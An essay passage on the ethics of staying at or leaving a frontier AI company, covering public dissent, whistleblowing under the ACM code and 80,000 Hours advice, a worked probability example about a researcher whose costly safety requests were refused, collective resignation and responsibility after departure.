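Carlsmith's promise to leave is too vague to test. He thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race on its own at some point, but his post does not describe what would show that the time had come. He expects that if he leaves, it will most likely be for more useful work elsewhere, not over the ethics of the job. He could fairly answer that nobody can list every event that ought to change his mind, but two or three examples would have helped readers hold him to his promise.

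### Disagreeing in public

Carlsmith published his views partly because people might otherwise take his employment as an endorsement of everything Anthropic does. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did something similar when they responded to Coxon.

Open disagreement can become as harmless as the doubts of Thomson's "favorite dove". Employees who speak frankly about extinction and then go back to work benefit the company by making it look honest. An outsider can ask whether such an employee criticises any particular decision. In replying to Coxon, Hubinger was blunt about the danger but did not ask Anthropic to do anything differently.

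In an online argument about Anthropic, one contributor said that people who give a company most of their working lives have a duty to find out what it is doing, and to object publicly if its leaders lobby against regulation. Another contributor doubted this, although he thought most of the staff trusted their leaders too much. He said safety staff are busy with safety work, and few have time to follow state legislation closely enough to second-guess the leadership usefully. He also thought they had sometimes been wrong about what the company must never do. It might be better, he suggested, to leave such judgements to someone with no stake in the company, who could do the work once for everybody.

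That division of labour works for lobbying, which outsiders can follow, but not for facts that only employees know. If an executive tells lawmakers that testing found nothing alarming, and a researcher on the testing team knows otherwise, no independent expert can correct him. The researcher has a duty to make sure the statement is corrected, first by asking the executive to do it himself.

The *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, states that members should treat the public good as their central concern and report signs of risks that might lead to harm. If leaders do nothing, a member may have to blow the whistle, though the code warns that careless reporting can itself cause harm. The code also states that if a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, those responsible must keep reassessing them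 or not deploy the system.

80,000 Hours is more cautious about speaking up than the ACM. It tells employees to choose which objections to raise, because some will hurt their careers, and it expects managers to listen more to someone who is very good at her job. The ACM is concerned with what a professional owes to strangers, and 80,000 Hours with how she can do the most good. They would probably give the same advice about a badly worded press release, but their advice differs when speaking up about a serious risk would lose her the influence she is trying to preserve. An employee who follows 80,000 Hours should decide beforehand which risks she will report whatever the consequences for her, or she may put off speaking up indefinitely to protect her influence.

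The ACM has little power to enforce its code. It can expel a member, but a researcher can train models without belonging to it, unlike a doctor, who needs a licence to practise.

### Refusals and records

An insider can also refuse a particular task without resigning. The best tasks to refuse are those that only she can do or that need her name, such as signing an assessment she believes is false. A colleague may sign instead, but she still avoids lying, and the colleague learns that somebody thought the assessment was false.

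If a researcher's manager ignores a serious warning, she can use the company's reporting channel, then approach the board, and then go to an authority she may legally tell. She should check her legal protection before each step. Asking for a reply by a set date helps, because managers can otherwise keep a complaint "under review" for as long as she is willing to wait. If she works on a team of four, she should assume that managers will guess who wrote an anonymous report.

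In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, the software engineer Antonin (2026) challenges people who say they can change things from the inside: "then show me what you changed". A researcher who stays could answer him with a written record of her requests and their outcomes. The challenge is fair, since someone who uses her influence to justify her job ought to have evidence of it. But Antonin goes too far when he concludes that companies never change from the inside, because his evidence is the resignations of two people who gave up on such change, Coxon and Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research in 2021.

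Confidentiality makes his demand hard to meet. Whatever the reason for the dismissals at OpenAI, they show how dangerous it can be to discuss internal matters on a private phone. The insider should keep her record on the company's own systems and get written permission before discussing it with anyone outside. If the company has given outside evaluators enough access, one of them could read the record and say publicly whether it supports her account, without revealing its contents.

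### The case of the twelve requests

Suppose an alignment researcher called Ruth joins a frontier AI company to influence how it releases models. In 18 months she makes twelve requests, and her managers grant nine. They let her attend release meetings, add a paragraph on uncertainty to a safety report, reword a warning to users, and make six other changes of similar size. None of the nine requires extra time or money from the company. Her managers refuse the three that would have delayed a release: two more weeks of testing, an outside review before launch, and a repeat of the safety tests after a late change to the model.

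Only the three requests that Ruth's managers refused help to show whether they will change a release because of what she says. They granted the other nine, a success rate of 75 per cent that would please most employees. But managers who cared nothing for her advice would also have granted those nine, because agreeing had no downside for them and kept her happy.

Some invented figures show how much. Imagine that her managers are either listening to her or humouring her. Both sorts grant 90 per cent of free requests. Managers who listen also grant half of the costly ones, while managers who humour her grant one in twenty. Ruth starts out thinking the two equally likely. The nine successes do not move her estimate at all, because both sorts of manager would have produced them equally often. Managers who listen would refuse all three costly requests with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. For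 managers who humour her, the figure is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. The chance that they are listening is now

0.125 / (0.125 + 0.857) ≈ 0.13

so a record of nine successes in twelve should have cut her confidence from 50 per cent to 13.

If they had granted just one of the costly requests, the same calculation would give about 73 per cent. That one extra success, making ten out of twelve instead of nine, would have greatly changed what she could conclude.

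Ruth also controls her own success rate. After a refusal or two, she will learn what her managers accept and may start asking only for that. If she stops asking for anything important, her rate could rise to 90 per cent in the next year.

Ruth's managers could answer that three requests are a small sample, and that all three may have been mistakes. Perhaps two more weeks of testing would have found nothing, and they gave her good reasons for thinking so. An easy request can also be valuable. Disconnecting a test machine from the internet takes a few minutes and might prevent a break-in. If one of the nine easy requests was like that, Ruth has done some good, even though she has learned little about what the company would give up for safety.

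Several findings could change her conclusion. An old release plan might show that managers had meant to skip a test but restored it after she objected, even though it took an extra week. She might also find that they refused the outside review before one launch but delayed the next launch to include it, though this would count for less if they did so only after an accident. She should look for such evidence before she gives up, and ask a colleague who disagrees with her to look too, because she is likely to remember the meetings that went well.

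If Ruth finds nothing, her plan to influence releases has failed, but that alone doesn't mean she must leave. 80,000 Hours thinks that influencing a company's decisions should rarely be a main reason to join. She could move to research that other companies and independent groups can use regardless of what her managers decide. But she would need to justify that job on its own merits, without counting her seat at the release meetings in its favour.

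### Leaving quietly, publicly or together

An insider has reason to leave when the company crosses one of her limits, when her plan fails and she has no better one, or when she can no longer speak honestly. She also has reason to leave if she could do more good elsewhere, even if the company has done nothing new. 80,000 Hours suggests alternatives at government institutes, think tanks and non-profits such as METR.

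A researcher who leaves will lose access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and the colleagues who know most about both. The company may also lose a check on its conduct. If she is the only person who understands a monitoring system, she should finish it or teach a colleague to run it before she goes, unless staying would mean taking part in something worse.

A researcher who leaves quietly keeps her friendships and her chances of being hired again, and doing so may be right when her reasons are personal or she has nothing new to tell. But a quiet departure gives her colleagues and the public no reason to change anything. If she leaves because of a danger, she should normally say so, name the decision that made her leave, and say what she wants done, without disclosing anything that would help an attacker.

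Coxon urged other researchers to use the moment "to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Many had been discussing the same fears privately. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes a message from one Anthropic employee: "Jacob took the group chat public." Some employees later pressed top executives for a pause, and others had formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to seek stronger safeguards.

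Employees who act together are harder to replace than one who acts alone. They could sign letters of resignation that take effect only if, say, a hundred colleagues sign too and the company refuses a specific request by a set date. Nobody would then have to leave alone, and managers would know how to keep them. But if managers refused, the company would lose its most worried employees all at once and would probably keep training models. The plan therefore makes most sense if the signers include people whom the company needs for its next model. If only the safety team signed, the threat would be weaker, because its members may be the employees managers find least convenient.

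### Responsibility after leaving

A researcher who resigns stops adding to the company's work, but if she improved a training method, the company will go on using it. On Gardner's view, even after she has left, she contributes to wrongs that the method helps to bring about. Leaving also cannot reduce her blame for past work, since that depends on what she knew and did at the time.

A researcher's responsibility for what her company does shrinks over time after she resigns. Other people decide how to use the method she developed, combine it with their own and eventually replace it, and she can no longer object in their meetings. She would bear little responsibility for a disaster caused ten years later by a system that owed almost nothing to her. But if the company released a dangerous model built on her work a month after she left, her resignation would reduce her responsibility very little.

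A researcher who has left can still repair some of the damage her work contributed to. The ACM's code requires people who have caused unintended harm to undo or reduce it as far as they can. A former pretraining researcher cannot take back the method she gave the company, but she can explain its dangers to regulators within the limits of the law, testify when a legislature asks, or work on defences against the kind of model she helped build. If she signed a misleading statement, she should correct it, because people may still be relying on it.

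A researcher who has resigned and called the work too dangerous to continue still profits from it while she holds shares in the company, and has a financial reason to soften her criticism. Selling the shares would remove that reason, and giving the money to people working to reduce the danger would make modest amends for her part in it. If she joins a rival to train its next model, she will be contributing to the danger again, and her earlier resignation will not excuse that.
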